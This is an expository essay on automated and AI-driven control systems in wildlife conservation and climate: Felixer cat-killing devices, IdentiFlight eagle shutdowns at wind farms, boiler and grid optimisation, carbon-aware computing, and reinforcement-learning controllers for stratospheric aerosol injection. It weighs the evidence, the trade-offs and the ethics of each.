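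AI cameras should reduce these errors, but the evidence from Sturt is weak. The camera models had no misfires in 601 nights of use, while the older models had 11 in 4,723. At the older models' rate, only one or two misfires would be expected in 601 nights, so the difference could easily be luck.

The sensitivity setting affects the risk to both cats and other species. Switching the older devices from "conservative" to "standard" roughly doubled the share of cats they fired at, from about 20 to 40 percent, but also raised the misfire rate for kangaroos from 0.41 to 2.25 percent. Holding fire also leads to animal deaths, because a cat that walks away keeps hunting. The state parks service allowed only the conservative setting for the first 24 months.

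### The dispute over killing

Supporters of *compassionate conservation* would object to a device that kills cats even if it never misfired. Arian Wallach, Marc Bekoff and colleagues made the case for the movement in *Summoning compassion to address the challenges of conservation* (2018). Its principles are to do no harm first, to treat individual animals as mattering, to include both native and introduced animals, and to seek peaceful coexistence. Like Regan, its supporters refuse to sacrifice an individual for the good of a population. They hold that a feral cat has done nothing wrong by hunting in a country to which people brought its ancestors.

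Matt Hayward and colleagues replied in *Deconstructing compassionate conservation* (2019) that there is nothing compassionate about leaving an introduced predator to harm far more native animals. Page estimates that a feral cat kills about two animals a day, or some 700 a year. This reply is based on harm to individual animals, so someone who doubts that a species has interests can still accept it.

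Defenders of the movement answer that the numbers alone do not justify the killing, since few people would accept killing a person on the same reasoning. They also hold that people are responsible for what they do to a cat in a way that they are not for what the cat does to a bilby. That distinction is less convincing in Australia because people introduced the cats there, so choosing not to stop them means allowing harm that people caused.

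The two sides also disagree about the alternatives to killing. Some compassionate conservationists would protect dingoes, which may suppress cats. Hayward and colleagues object that frightening cats with a larger predator is not kind. Rickards and colleagues say that trapping, neutering and releasing cats takes a lot of effort for limited benefit and still leaves native prey exposed. The same recognition software could also be used to exclude cats without killing them. DCCEEW describes trials of AI-operated gates that let native animals through and keep feral cats out.

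Judging by the field results, people who accept killing to save native species have a strong case in a fenced paddock, where managers can remove the last cat and stop. In the Western Australian forests, managers would have to keep killing as new cats arrived. The case there is unproven because killing a cat spares 700 animals a year only if no other cat takes its place.

Killing starfish is easier for a sentientist to accept, because starfish have no brain and it is doubtful that they suffer, but it is harder to defend for anyone who justifies culling on the grounds that the animals do not belong where they live.

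### What changes when software selects the animal

Poison baits have long killed animals other than their targets. In a study at Sturt that Pedler and colleagues cite, birds removed 57.5 percent of the baits laid for foxes and wild dogs, and the foxes and dogs took none. The Felixer is far more selective than bait, and it photographs everything that passes it, so people can check for errors afterwards.

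A Felixer removes the judgement of a human shooter, who can notice a pet's collar, hold fire, or shoot a wounded animal again. It has no way to follow up a failed shot. At Sturt, staff knew of 24 firings that did not kill the cat. In 18 of these, users had loaded too few cartridges, so the device made a loud noise but released no gel. One collared cat that experienced this was tracked near other Felixers for nine months without walking in front of one.

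Trapping can be automated without automating the killing. Bush Heritage Australia is testing a trap that catches a cat and alerts staff by phone. This saves most of the driving, and a person still goes to the trap, looks at the animal and decides what to do with it.

A faulty software rule also affects every device that runs it, whereas a careless shooter endangers animals in only one place. The manufacturer changed the Felixer's software 11 times during the Sturt trial, and each update could alter which animals the devices would spray. A false alarm from a system that stops wind turbines for birds wastes some electricity, but a false alarm from a Felixer sprays poison on the wrong animal. This is a good reason to test each update in photo-only mode before arming the devices again.

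Responsibility is also harder to assign, because the designers write the rule, the parks service chooses the setting and the ranger loads the poison. Reardon-Smith observes that the ethical debate about facial recognition in humans has hardly covered its use on animals.

### Who gave permission, and whether suffering counts

Australia's national pesticide regulator registered the Felixer in late 2022, according to Pedler and colleagues. States add their own rules. NSW EPA's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022* requires trained users, a risk assessment, warning signs and 72 hours' notice to landholders within a kilometre. Individuals who break the order can be fined up to A$60,000. Dempster reported in *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria* that Victoria has since approved the cartridges for use against feral cats on specified public land, where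 managers need a permit.

The New South Wales order sets no conditions on how the targeted animal dies, although other laws still apply. Animal ethics committees approved the trials at Sturt and in Western Australia, so people considered welfare before the devices were deployed. But welfare plays no part in the decision to fire, which depends on whether the animal is a target and whether the gel will hit it.

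The cats do not die instantly. At Sturt, the four collared cats with usable records stopped moving 1.5 to 7 hours after the device fired, with an average of 3.4 hours. The collars recorded movement, so they cannot show how long the cats were in distress. Action Network hosts a petition, *Demand an APVMA review today*, calling for the regulator to reconsider its approval of 1080 altogether.

Designers could give suffering some weight by treating every firing as a harm that the expected benefit to native animals must outweigh, and by counting a slower poison as a greater harm. Managers could also limit the devices to certain times of year. The *Feral cat management tool* guidance already tells users not to arm Felixers where protected dingoes are raising pups. It has no similar rule for when feral cats are raising kittens, which may starve if a Felixer kills their mother.

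## Wind farms, power plants and grids: AI control for wildlife and emissions

Wind farm managers can tolerate more false alarms than people who use Felixers, so they can use a cautious system. If a camera mistakes a swan for an eagle, a turbine stops for a minute or two. But another power plant usually has to make up the lost electricity, and it may burn coal or gas.

### From a bird in the sky to a stopped turbine

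IdentiFlight, made by the American company Boulder Imaging, detects eagles and stops the turbines they approach. *Eagles enter rotor-swept zones of wind turbines at rates that vary* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works at Top of the World, a 110-turbine wind farm in Wyoming.

1. Eight fixed wide-angle cameras on a tower pick up moving objects.
2. A steerable stereo camera turns towards the object, estimates its distance and photographs it ten times a second.
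3. Software classifies objects within a kilometre as eagles or not. It acts only if it is at least 90 percent confident that it has found an eagle.
4. The software compares the eagle's position with two imaginary cylinders around each turbine. An eagle inside the inner cylinder, 150 metres in radius, always triggers a shutdown. Between there and the outer cylinder, at 350 metres, it triggers one only if its flight path would reach the blades within a set time, which was ten seconds for much of the study.
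5. The turbine slows down, and restarts once the eagle has left.

Many of these shutdowns are unnecessary. Of 10,222 approaches within 150 metres of a turbine, only 29.5 percent continued into the space the blades sweep. The share ranged from 19 percent at the safest turbine to 45 percent at the riskiest, yet every turbine used the same rule. Larger cylinders around the riskier turbines and smaller ones around the safer ones might protect more eagles for the same loss of power.

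Inside the inner cylinder, the rule is a hard constraint, so the turbine stops however much its electricity is worth. A weighted objective would compare the risk to the eagle with the price of power, and might keep the turbine spinning when prices are high. The constraint protects the eagle better, but managers still weigh eagle safety against electricity when they set the radius in advance. At Top of the World, they reduced the inner radius from 200 to 150 metres in August 2018. The operator of Cattle Hill, a wind farm in Tasmania, told RenewEconomy that it had also reduced its detection radius and let turbines restart sooner.

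### How many eagles the shutdowns save

The main evidence comes from comparing Top of the World with a wind farm about 15 kilometres away that had no such system. Researchers counted dead eagles at both sites before and after the cameras were installed. *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines* (2021) reported that deaths fell by 63 percent at Top of the World and rose by 113 percent at the other site. If deaths at Top of the World would otherwise have risen by the same percentage, the cameras cut them by 82 percent, with an interval of 75 to 89 percent.

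Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, argued that this was far too precise. The study had only one year of data after the change, at one site, and ignored year-to-year variation in deaths. It also assumed that whatever happened at the neighbouring site would have happened at Top of the World without the system. Their corrected estimate was a 50 percent reduction, with an interval from an 89 percent reduction to a 159 percent increase. The original team replied in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations* (2023) that the data did support the system.

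By then the team had published a more careful analysis. *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2022) compared 66 turbines of the same model at each site, left out the year of installation, and corrected for carcasses that searchers missed.

| Site | Carcasses before (4 years) | Carcasses after (16 months) | Estimated deaths a year, before | Estimated deaths a year, after |
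| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top of the World | 18 | 2 | 4.48 | 1.54 |
| Neighbouring site | 7 | 4 | 1.84 | 3.92 |

Deaths at the neighbouring site roughly doubled. If they had done the same at Top of the World, the expected number would be

4.48 × (3.92 ÷ 1.84) ≈ 9.5 a year

The estimate of 1.54 is 84 percent lower, close to the paper's figure of 85 percent. Its interval was 12 to 100 percent, which is much more believable than the first one. The result still depends heavily on the neighbouring site, where deaths rose by only a few birds. If deaths there had stayed level, the same calculation would give a reduction of 66 percent.

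The cameras probably do save eagles, but nobody can yet say whether they prevent half the deaths or nearly all of them. The comparison may also understate what shutdowns achieve, because the cameras replaced human observers. Duke Energy, which runs the site, had employed people to watch for eagles and order shutdowns since 2014. At 13 wind farms in southern Spain, human observers halved the deaths of griffon vultures.

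### Blind spots at Cattle Hill

Cattle Hill has 48 turbines and a longer record, though no comparison site. According to *Annual Compliance Report 2025* (Bembrick, 2025), its turbines killed nine endangered Tasmanian wedge-tailed eagles in five years of full operation. A forecast made before construction had predicted 16. Eight died in the first three years. If the deaths had been spread randomly over the five years, there would be about a 7 percent chance of one or none in the last two, so the drop in deaths is probably real.

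The company that operates the wind farm wrote these reports, and its forecast is a weak baseline. Rogers (2022), in *Assessment of effectiveness of the IdentiFlight avian detection system*, notes that the forecast was based on ten eagles and four nests on the site. By 2022 the cameras had revealed up to 15 eagles, and there were seven nests. More eagles would normally cause more collisions, so the cameras may have prevented more deaths than a comparison with the forecast suggests.

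The software had learned to recognise American golden eagles, and the operator needed about four months to collect enough pictures of the Tasmanian birds to retrain it. Bird experts labelled the difficult images. There were too few pictures of white-bellied sea eagles, so the system treated any bird with a similar wingspan as an eagle. It therefore also stopped turbines for cormorants and black swans, which was a sensible trade-off for protecting a rare bird.

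The failures had more to do with an accidental override and blocked camera views than with recognising eagles. Before the first death, the system ordered a shutdown, but an operator accidentally overrode it. The company then changed the controls so that nobody could override a shutdown for an eagle. Later deaths clustered around turbines that trees hid from the cameras. After one eagle died there, the landowner refused to let the wind farm operator remove the trees, and agreed only after another had died. Rules protecting a forest that stores carbon prevented further clearing, so trees still blocked the cameras' view of eagles. In October 2023 the wind farm operator got around this by putting a camera on a 30-metre tower, above the treetops.

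The system also protects only the birds that people set it to protect. In 2024–25, searchers at Cattle Hill found 92 dead birds and 29 dead bats. The birds included one wedge-tailed eagle, five blue-winged parrots and two white-throated needletails. Australia lists the parrot and the needletail as vulnerable. A parrot can fly straight at the blades without triggering a shutdown, and most bats fly when the cameras can't see them.

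People have to count carcasses because IdentiFlight does not record collisions. In 2025 a manager told a conference that Cattle Hill had gone more than a year and a half without a death. RenewEconomy later corrected its article *Wind farm bird protection continues to cut eagle deaths* because the compliance report showed an eagle had died in October 2024. The article also reports that a newer version of IdentiFlight was running at Musselroe, another Tasmanian wind farm, and that developers had proposed more than 500 units for mainland Australia.

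### The electricity lost for each eagle

According to Gifford (2025), in *Annual Environmental Review 2025*, shutdowns at Cattle Hill rose from 459 a day in 2020 to 628 a day in 2024, but their average length fell from about three minutes to 1.35. Total lost time halved, from 22.2 turbine-hours a day to 11.1. With 48 turbines, a day has 1,152 turbine-hours, so the loss in 2024 was about 1 percent.

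These figures allow a rough estimate of the cost per eagle. Averaged over the five years, shutdowns took 14.4 turbine-hours a day, or about 26,000 in total. Each turbine can produce 3.1 megawatts. Assuming that the turbines would have run at 35 percent of full power on average, the wind farm lost

26,000 × 3.1 × 0.35 ≈ 28,000 megawatt-hours

The wind farm killed seven fewer eagles than predicted, so it gave up about 4,000 megawatt-hours of electricity for each eagle saved. The true figure could easily be half or double that, since nobody knows how many eagles would have died without the cameras.

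The climate effect of the lost electricity depends on which plant replaced it. A coal plant emits roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and an efficient gas plant about 0.4, so the extra emissions per eagle would be about 4,000 tonnes with coal and 1,600 with gas. Tasmania gets most of its power from dams, which can release more water immediately with almost no emissions. But Tasmania then can't use that water later to send power by cable to Victoria, where coal plants supply much of the electricity, so stopping a turbine for an eagle may cause some extra coal burning there weeks afterwards.

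Saving eagles by not building wind farms gives up far more electricity per eagle. O'Brien and Hagerty (2023), in *The Tradeoff Between Wildlife Conservation and Renewable Energy*, studied what happened after the US government began prosecuting wind companies for killing eagles in 2013. Counties with many golden eagles added less wind power than similar counties with few. The difference was 426 megawatts a year, and those turbines would have killed about eight eagles annually. If they ran at an average of 35 percent of full power, the lost electricity would be about 160,000 megawatt-hours per eagle, or 40 times the estimate for Cattle Hill.

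O'Brien and Hagerty value the lost wind power at $57 million a year if it would have replaced fossil fuels, or $144 million if it would have added to the supply. They value each eagle at up to $169,000, based on the fines in a recent case, and conclude that the policy overvalues wildlife. Applying their figures to Cattle Hill gives a cost per eagle saved of about $175,000 in climate damage or $440,000 in electricity. Shutdowns would roughly break even on the first measure and cost more than the eagle's assigned value on the second. But a fine is a poor measure of what a life is worth to the eagle, or what a breeding adult is worth to an endangered population. O'Brien and Hagerty also acknowledge that developers may have built some of the missing turbines elsewhere, in which case the policy cost less than they estimate.

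REWI's *Wind Energy Interactions with Wildlife* points out that climate change is itself one of the main threats to wildlife. The 4,000 tonnes of emissions therefore harm other animals as well as people, although nobody can say which animals. Someone who wants to keep the Tasmanian eagle from dying out has good reason to accept the loss. But minimizing total suffering would require knowing how a tonne of carbon dioxide affects wild animals, and no reliable estimate exists.

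### Tuning a coal boiler

Other systems try to reduce pollution from power plants. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe software that adjusts how a coal-fired boiler burns fuel, for example by changing the supply of coal and air. They deployed it at four large coal plants in China.

An agent cannot learn by trial and error on a working boiler, because a bad choice could damage it. DeepThermal instead uses *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the agent learns from records of what human operators did. The software first uses these records to build a simulator of the boiler, then trains the agent on a mixture of real and simulated data. The agent could learn actions that work only because the simulator is wrong. To prevent this, the software discards simulated results where small disturbances change the simulator's predictions a lot, and penalises those that look unlike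 anything in the records.

The reward has two terms:

reward = α × combustion efficiency + (1 − α) × reduction in nitrogen oxides

Nitrogen oxides are gases that damage people's lungs and contribute to acid rain. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The constraints are to meet the demand for power and keep temperature and pressure within safe limits, so the agent is not supposed to raise efficiency by running the boiler unsafely. Carbon dioxide has no term of its own, but a more efficient boiler emits less of it because it burns less coal for the same power.

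In tests at a working plant, efficiency rose by at most about half a percent within an hour. Saving half a percent is worthwhile at a large plant. One that emits 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would avoid 10,000 tonnes, though running for two extra days would cancel that saving.

Over thirty years, DeepThermal's half-percent savings add up to about 55 days of a plant's normal emissions. If the owner kept the plant open two months longer because of the lower fuel bill, and clean power would otherwise have replaced it, the software would have made climate change slightly worse. There is no evidence that DeepThermal has prolonged any plant's life, and a saving this small would rarely determine when a plant closes. But the reward counts emissions only while the plant runs, so the software could not detect this harm if it happened. The reduction in nitrogen oxides is a more certain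 benefit, at least for people and forests downwind.

### Choosing which power plants run

Grid operators decide many times a day how much each power plant should produce, which they call *dispatch*. In a simple form, the software solves this problem:

minimise Σ<sub>i</sub> (c<sub>i</sub> + p·e<sub>i</sub>) g<sub>i</sub>

subject to Σ<sub>i</sub> g<sub>i</sub> = D and 0 ≤ g<sub>i</sub> ≤ G<sub>i</sub>

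Plant i produces g<sub>i</sub> megawatt-hours at a cost of c<sub>i</sub> each, emits e<sub>i</sub> tonnes per megawatt-hour, and can produce at most G<sub>i</sub>. D is the demand, and p is the price of a tonne of carbon dioxide. Real versions add limits on power lines and keep some plants in reserve for breakdowns. Reliability is a constraint, so the software may not accept a blackout in order to cut emissions, however large the cut.

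Suppose coal power costs $40 per megawatt-hour and emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide, while gas power costs $60 and emits 0.4 tonnes. Without a carbon price, the software runs coal first. With a carbon price of p dollars a tonne, it switches to gas first when 40 + p exceeds 60 + 0.4p, or when p is above about $33. A lower carbon price would raise electricity bills without changing which plant runs first.

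A government can instead cap emissions. The software then runs the plant on cheaper coal until emissions approach the limit, and uses gas to stay under it. A cap makes total emissions more predictable than a carbon price does, but it leaves the cost per tonne uncertain. If several plants share one cap and always use it up, a tonne that DeepThermal saves at one plant lets another emit a tonne more, so total emissions don't fall.

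Grid operators already use optimisation software for dispatch and machine learning to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. Trained agents that control the grid have mostly been used in simulators. The French grid operator RTE, for example, has run competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which agents try to keep a simulated grid from overloading.

### Moving computing to cleaner hours

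Electricity users can also cut emissions by choosing when to use power. *Carbon-aware scheduling* moves flexible work, such as processing videos, to hours when electricity is cleaner. But "cleaner" has two meanings, and the cleanest hours can differ depending on which one is used.

*Average emissions* are a grid's total emissions divided by its total output. *Marginal emissions* are the emissions that one more megawatt-hour would add. In an invented grid that needs 90 megawatt-hours each hour, coal costs less than gas and can supply up to 50 of them.

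| Hour | Wind | Coal | Gas | Average (tonnes per MWh) | Marginal (tonnes per MWh) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm evening | 30 | 50 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| Windy night | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |

A data centre that moved one megawatt-hour of work from evening to night would add 0.6 tonnes of emissions. In the evening the coal plant is already at its limit, so a gas plant would supply any extra power, but at night the coal plant has room to produce more. The data centre would still report a saving of 0.27 tonnes, because average emissions per megawatt-hour are much lower at night.

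Marginal emissions are the right measure for a single decision about when to run a job, but they are harder to estimate because nobody can observe which plant would have responded if demand had been different. They can also mislead over several years. If many users reliably move their work to windy nights, investors have more reason to build wind farms, and the extra demand no longer falls on coal.

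Google has used carbon-aware scheduling in its data centres since 2020. *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (Radovanović et al., 2021) describes how the system forecasts each day's flexible work and limits the computing capacity available to it in high-carbon hours. The daily work still had to get done, a constraint like the grid's own. Power use in high-carbon hours fell by 1 to 2 percent. Because the system relied on forecasts of average emissions, this result does not show whether, or by how much, the grid's emissions fell.

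A newer trial, in Phoenix in 2025, aimed to relieve the grid at busy times. Software from Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25 percent for three hours by slowing flexible jobs while protecting urgent ones. The trial showed that data centres can use less power when supplies are short, though a single cluster is tiny by the industry's standards.

### AI's own electricity and water

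The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total, and projected that this would more than double by 2030. It estimated the resulting emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, rising to 300 million by 2035, or as much as 500 million if AI grew especially fast.

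The same report estimated that existing uses of AI could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 if industries adopted them widely, nearly three times the highest estimate for data centre emissions. But the agency warned that nothing currently ensures such adoption, and that cheaper energy services could lead people to use more of them. Companies are already installing the equipment that produces data centre emissions, while most of the savings depend on decisions that other people have yet to make.

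Subtracting one total from the other is also misleading. The data centre figure covers everything from streaming video to chatbots, and the systems that detect eagles or tune boilers use very little of that computing. A power company could install a boiler controller whether or not anyone built another large language model, so the controller's savings don't justify the model's electricity. Comparing each system's savings with its own consumption is fairer. On that basis, a useful controller at a large plant would almost certainly save more than it consumed, unless it kept the plant open longer.

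The agency estimated that data centres use about 560 billion litres of water a year, including the water used to generate their electricity, and that this could roughly double by 2030. Water use is harder to offset than carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a saving in China can make up for emissions in Arizona. But if a data centre draws down a river in a dry summer, saving water elsewhere doesn't help the fish in that river.

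## Solar geoengineering: algorithms that choose where to cool the planet

Unlike cutting carbon dioxide emissions, reflecting sunlight affects the climate differently depending on where people do it. *Stratospheric aerosol injection* is a proposal to cool the Earth by using high-flying aircraft to spray a gas such as sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form tiny particles that reflect some incoming sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions do this naturally. Poulin (2026), in *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, puts the cooling in the year after Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption at 0.2 to 0.6°C.

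The algorithms described here have run only in climate models, and nobody has injected enough gas to change the climate. Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits", told US regulators in 2025 that its balloons had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide. *Using optimization tools to explore stratospheric aerosol injection strategies* (Brody, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that cooling the Earth by 1°C in a climate model takes between 11 and 17 million tonnes a year, depending on the latitudes of injection.

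### Why it is a control problem

An operator would have to decide how much gas to inject, at which latitudes and in which seasons. Injecting at the equator tends to make the tropics too cold and leave the poles too warm. Injecting in only one hemisphere moves the tropical rain belt towards the other hemisphere. In Brody's model, injecting only at 30° north pushed the belt about four degrees of latitude south for every degree of cooling. The climate also responds slowly and varies from year to year, so nobody could calculate the right amounts in advance. Researchers therefore use *feedback control*. Like a thermostat, the software compares the measured climate with a target and adjusts the injections.

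The standard controller tracks three temperature measures, each an average over the Earth's surface, where T is the temperature at latitude ψ:

- T<sub>0</sub> = average of T
- T<sub>1</sub> = average of T × sin ψ
- T<sub>2</sub> = average of T × ½(3 sin² ψ − 1)

The first is the global mean. Because sin ψ is positive in the north and negative in the south, T<sub>1</sub> rises when the north warms more than the south. The multiplier in T<sub>2</sub> runs from −½ at the equator to 1 at the poles, so T<sub>2</sub> rises when the poles warm more than the tropics. *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024) describes how the controller holds all three near their targets by injecting sulphur dioxide at 15° and 30° in each hemisphere, about 21.5 kilometres up, and setting new rates at the end of each model year.

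A simple controller with one target follows a rule like this:

injection = K<sub>p</sub> × current error + K<sub>i</sub> × sum of past errors

In *Idealized modeling of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment scenarios with two non-cooperative actors*, Määttänen, Ravetta and colleagues use a temperature rule that sets the yearly injection, in millions of tonnes of sulphur, at 0.8 (K<sub>p</sub>) times the current temperature error plus 0.6 (K<sub>i</sub>) times the error accumulated over time. If the world has been 0.5°C too warm for two years, the rule gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0, or 1 million tonnes a year. The second term grows for as long as the world stays too warm, so the controller does not settle at a temperature slightly above the target.

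Controllers of this kind are usually stable and take little computing to design. They keep regional temperatures fairly steady but control rainfall less well. Engineers have to work out by hand how each injection affects each target, and nobody has used such a controller for more than three targets at once.

### An agent that learned where to put the particles

*Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold, 2019) proposed training an agent to control aerosol injection. It warned that careless injection could have catastrophic regional effects and set off conflicts between states. *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Quan, Koll and colleagues, December 2025) reported training such an agent in a simplified global climate model.

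They doubled the model's carbon dioxide all at once. Without geoengineering, this warmed the simulated climate by a further 2.67°C in 30 years. Each month, the agent received five-year averages of the changes in temperature and in precipitation minus evaporation, which on land is roughly the water left for rivers and soils. It then set the concentration of particles in seven latitude bands. The training method pairs two neural networks, as in the Folsom Reservoir study.

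The reward for each month is

r = −√(T² + W²)

T is the average size of the temperature deviation from the present climate, divided by the same measure under doubled carbon dioxide with no geoengineering. W is the same ratio for precipitation minus evaporation. A perfect month scores 0, and a month as bad as one without geoengineering scores −√2, or about −1.41.

In an invented example, two plans leave different deviations.

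| Plan | Temperature (T) | Water (W) | Score, equal weights | Score, T² counted three times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.63 | **−0.69** |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | **−0.57** | −0.80 |

If the formula added the two deviations without squaring them, the plans would tie at 0.8. Squaring makes large deviations count for more, so B ranks higher when the two terms have equal weight. A ranks higher when the squared temperature term is multiplied by more than about 1.67, for example by 3. Plan A might suit a coral reef that is close to its heat limit, while plan B might suit a wetland that depends on rain.

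Even the choice of equal weights is a judgement, as it was for otters and abalone. It means that halving the change in temperature counts as much as halving the change in water, which is convenient but isn't based on what any ecosystem needs.

Quan and colleagues gave the agent three tasks:

- *Stabilise the climate.* Injections start when carbon dioxide doubles, and the agent tries to keep the present climate.
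- *Reverse warming.* Injections start about five years later, when the model is more than 2.5°C above its preindustrial temperature. The agent tries to restore the present climate.
- *Reverse warming in the tropics.* Injections start equally late, but the reward counts only temperature, and only within 30° of the equator.

On the first task, the total reward over 360 months rose from −400 to −99 after 34 training episodes and then stopped improving. The best plan with a constant, uniform concentration scored −124. The monthly average was therefore −0.28 for the agent and −0.34 for the constant plan, a moderate gain over a very simple plan. Quan and colleagues did not compare the agent with the standard controllers, so they have not shown that learning works better than existing methods. Their model also has a simplified ocean, and the agent places particles exactly where it chooses, while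 a real operator could only choose where to inject them and let the winds spread them.

The third task leaves out the most. Its reward gives zero weight to rainfall everywhere and to all regions more than 30° from the equator, which make up half of the Earth's surface. The stated motive is to reduce human heat stress, which is a serious reason to cool the tropics, but an agent with this reward would get no reward for avoiding harm to a northern forest.

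Even a global average gives little weight to a small region. The land and sea north of 70°N cover about 3 percent of the Earth's surface, so 1°C of leftover warming there lowers the temperature score only as much as 0.03°C everywhere. The trained agent left the poles too warm and the tropics too cold. The cause is probably partly physical, since dimming sunlight has the least effect where there is little of it. But fixing the Arctic would also have raised the agent's reward only slightly.

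When injections started late, the agent injected about 50 percent more particles at first than it needed later, and reduced the amount over ten years. Oceans hold heat for a long time, and every month away from the target lowered the total reward, so large early injections produced a higher total. Quan and colleagues warn that operators would struggle to increase injections that fast and still test for side effects. The reward also has no term for the speed of cooling, although rapid change can harm species even if the final climate suits them.

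### What a temperature target can do to rain

Pursuing a target can also damage something the target leaves out. In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) warmed the ocean surface in an atmospheric model by 4°C. Their software then cooled it in five latitude bands to bring land temperatures back to normal.

The software used the model to calculate directly how a small change in each band's cooling would change the score. It did not use reinforcement learning. Because weather is chaotic, these direct calculations become unreliable beyond about two weeks, so the software planned eight days at a time.

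If d is the temperature error at each place on land, the software minimised

L = (average of d)² + β × (variance of d)

plus small penalties for strong or abruptly changing cooling. With β at 0, only the average over all land matters. With β at 0.5, the pattern matters too. Suppose half the land is 2°C too warm and the other half is 2°C too cold. The average error is zero, so the first version gives a perfect score, while the second gives an error of 0.5 × 4 = 2.

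Both versions removed a similar share of the average warming on land, about 92 percent for the pattern version. But the version aimed at the average put 34 percent of its cooling at the equator, where it suppressed the clouds that bring tropical rain. Warming had made the equatorial region too wet, and this version made it too dry by a similar amount. The pattern version spread the cooling out and used about 10 percent more in total. It nearly restored rainfall, evaporation and humidity, although its score included none of them. Its rainfall error at the equator was almost ten times smaller than the other version's.

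The world's largest rainforests grow near the equator. A government could easily dry them out unintentionally by choosing average land temperature as a neutral-sounding target. Dubey and colleagues recommend checking each strategy against variables not included in its score. This is good advice for any proxy target, including protected area, which CAPTAIN maximised in one of its tests.

It is less certain that a better temperature pattern would also restore rain in practice. Dubey and colleagues modeled direct cooling of the sea surface, which leaves out the particles and the ocean's own response. In earlier aerosol simulations they cite, holding the three standard temperature measures steady did not restore rainfall, so controllers had to target rainfall as well.

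Their strategy did work in two other models that use machine learning, where it restored temperature and rainfall patterns better than uniform cooling. But a fixed plan that used the strategy's average cooling in each band did about as well, so adjusting the pattern every eight days added no measurable benefit.

### Different models, different plans

Brody and colleagues' 2025 study looked for the best mix of injections at seven latitudes, using a score of this form:

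J = γ × (mean squared temperature change) + (1 − γ) × (mean squared rainfall change)

No plan was best for both temperature and rainfall. The best plan for rainfall alone left the tropics too warm and the poles too cold. But the software could nearly meet five broad targets at once: the three standard temperature measures, the position of the tropical rain belt and the extent of Arctic sea ice in September.

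The optimised plans were often only slightly better than existing ones. At 1°C of cooling, many of the differences were no larger than the errors in the method or the climate's natural variation. Brody and colleagues think any real programme would take decades to reach that much cooling, if it ever did. In the early years, avoiding a lopsided plan may therefore matter more than choosing among the good ones.

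Adding a second climate model revealed a larger problem. *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM* (Brody, MacMartin and colleagues, 2026) found that the best strategies differed substantially between the American model, CESM, and the British one, UKESM. The best injections were mainly at low latitudes in CESM and at high latitudes in UKESM. The models differ mostly in where greenhouse gases warm the Earth, and much less in how the particles cool it. Injecting at 15° and 60° in both hemispheres worked reasonably well in both models.

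An agent trained in one model could therefore learn a plan that is wrong for the real planet. Brody and colleagues expect the uncertainty to shrink during a deployment, as people observe what happens. Feedback would help, but it corrects errors only in the variables the controller measures, and only after they occur.

People outside the programme might also take a long time to discover which plan an operator was following. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, trained software to identify which of five strategies was in use from its effects on simulated temperature, rainfall and sea ice. The software needed about 8 to 14 years of data after injections began. It could never distinguish the strategies by global temperature alone, because all five held it at the same level. A conservation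 group that suspected a harmful choice of latitudes would have to track the aircraft or the particles, or wait about a decade for evidence in the climate record.

### Ecosystems outside the formula

These scores account for animals, plants and ecosystems only indirectly, through temperature, water and sea ice. Määttänen and colleagues mention "ecosystem services", the benefits that people get from nature, as a possible target, but their controllers track only temperature or monsoon rain.

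Climate variables are reasonable proxies for some purposes, since heat and drought kill many organisms, but they don't capture other effects of the particles or of the carbon dioxide that remains in the air. Carbon dioxide would keep acidifying the oceans, so a reef could have water at the target temperature and still have trouble building its skeleton. The particles would scatter sunlight, which changes how much light reaches leaves in the shade. They could also deplete ozone, according to models reviewed by a UN Environment Programme panel in *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone, ultraviolet radiation*, and ozone loss could change how much ultraviolet light reaches living things.

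Poulin reports that there has been little to no research on how these changes would affect plants, animals and microorganisms. Bossert and Palmer (2026), in *Geoengineering and Animal Ethics*, observe that ethical discussion of geoengineering has been almost exclusively about humans.

Results are mixed. *Stratospheric aerosol injection geoengineering has the potential to increase land carbon storage* (Parry, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) found that injections could partly protect the Amazon from losing carbon as the climate warms, but that plant growth and carbon storage fell in eastern Africa, Indonesia and the far north. A preprint summarised by Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026) found that injections slowed the loss of Arctic permafrost but preserved less of it than moderate emission cuts would. These findings come from simulations, which *Impacts of Solar Geoengineering through Stratospheric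 Aerosol Injection on Terrestrial Ecosystems* (Harper, Francois and colleagues, 2026) describes as the only tool for estimating global effects.

Designers could put species into the score more directly. In a thesis, Del Cuore (2023) examined when more than 26,000 species of land vertebrates would face potentially dangerous temperatures under aerosol injection. An agent could learn to minimise that exposure. Its designers would have to decide whether a common frog counts as much as an endangered one. The measure would also leave out insects, plants and marine life.

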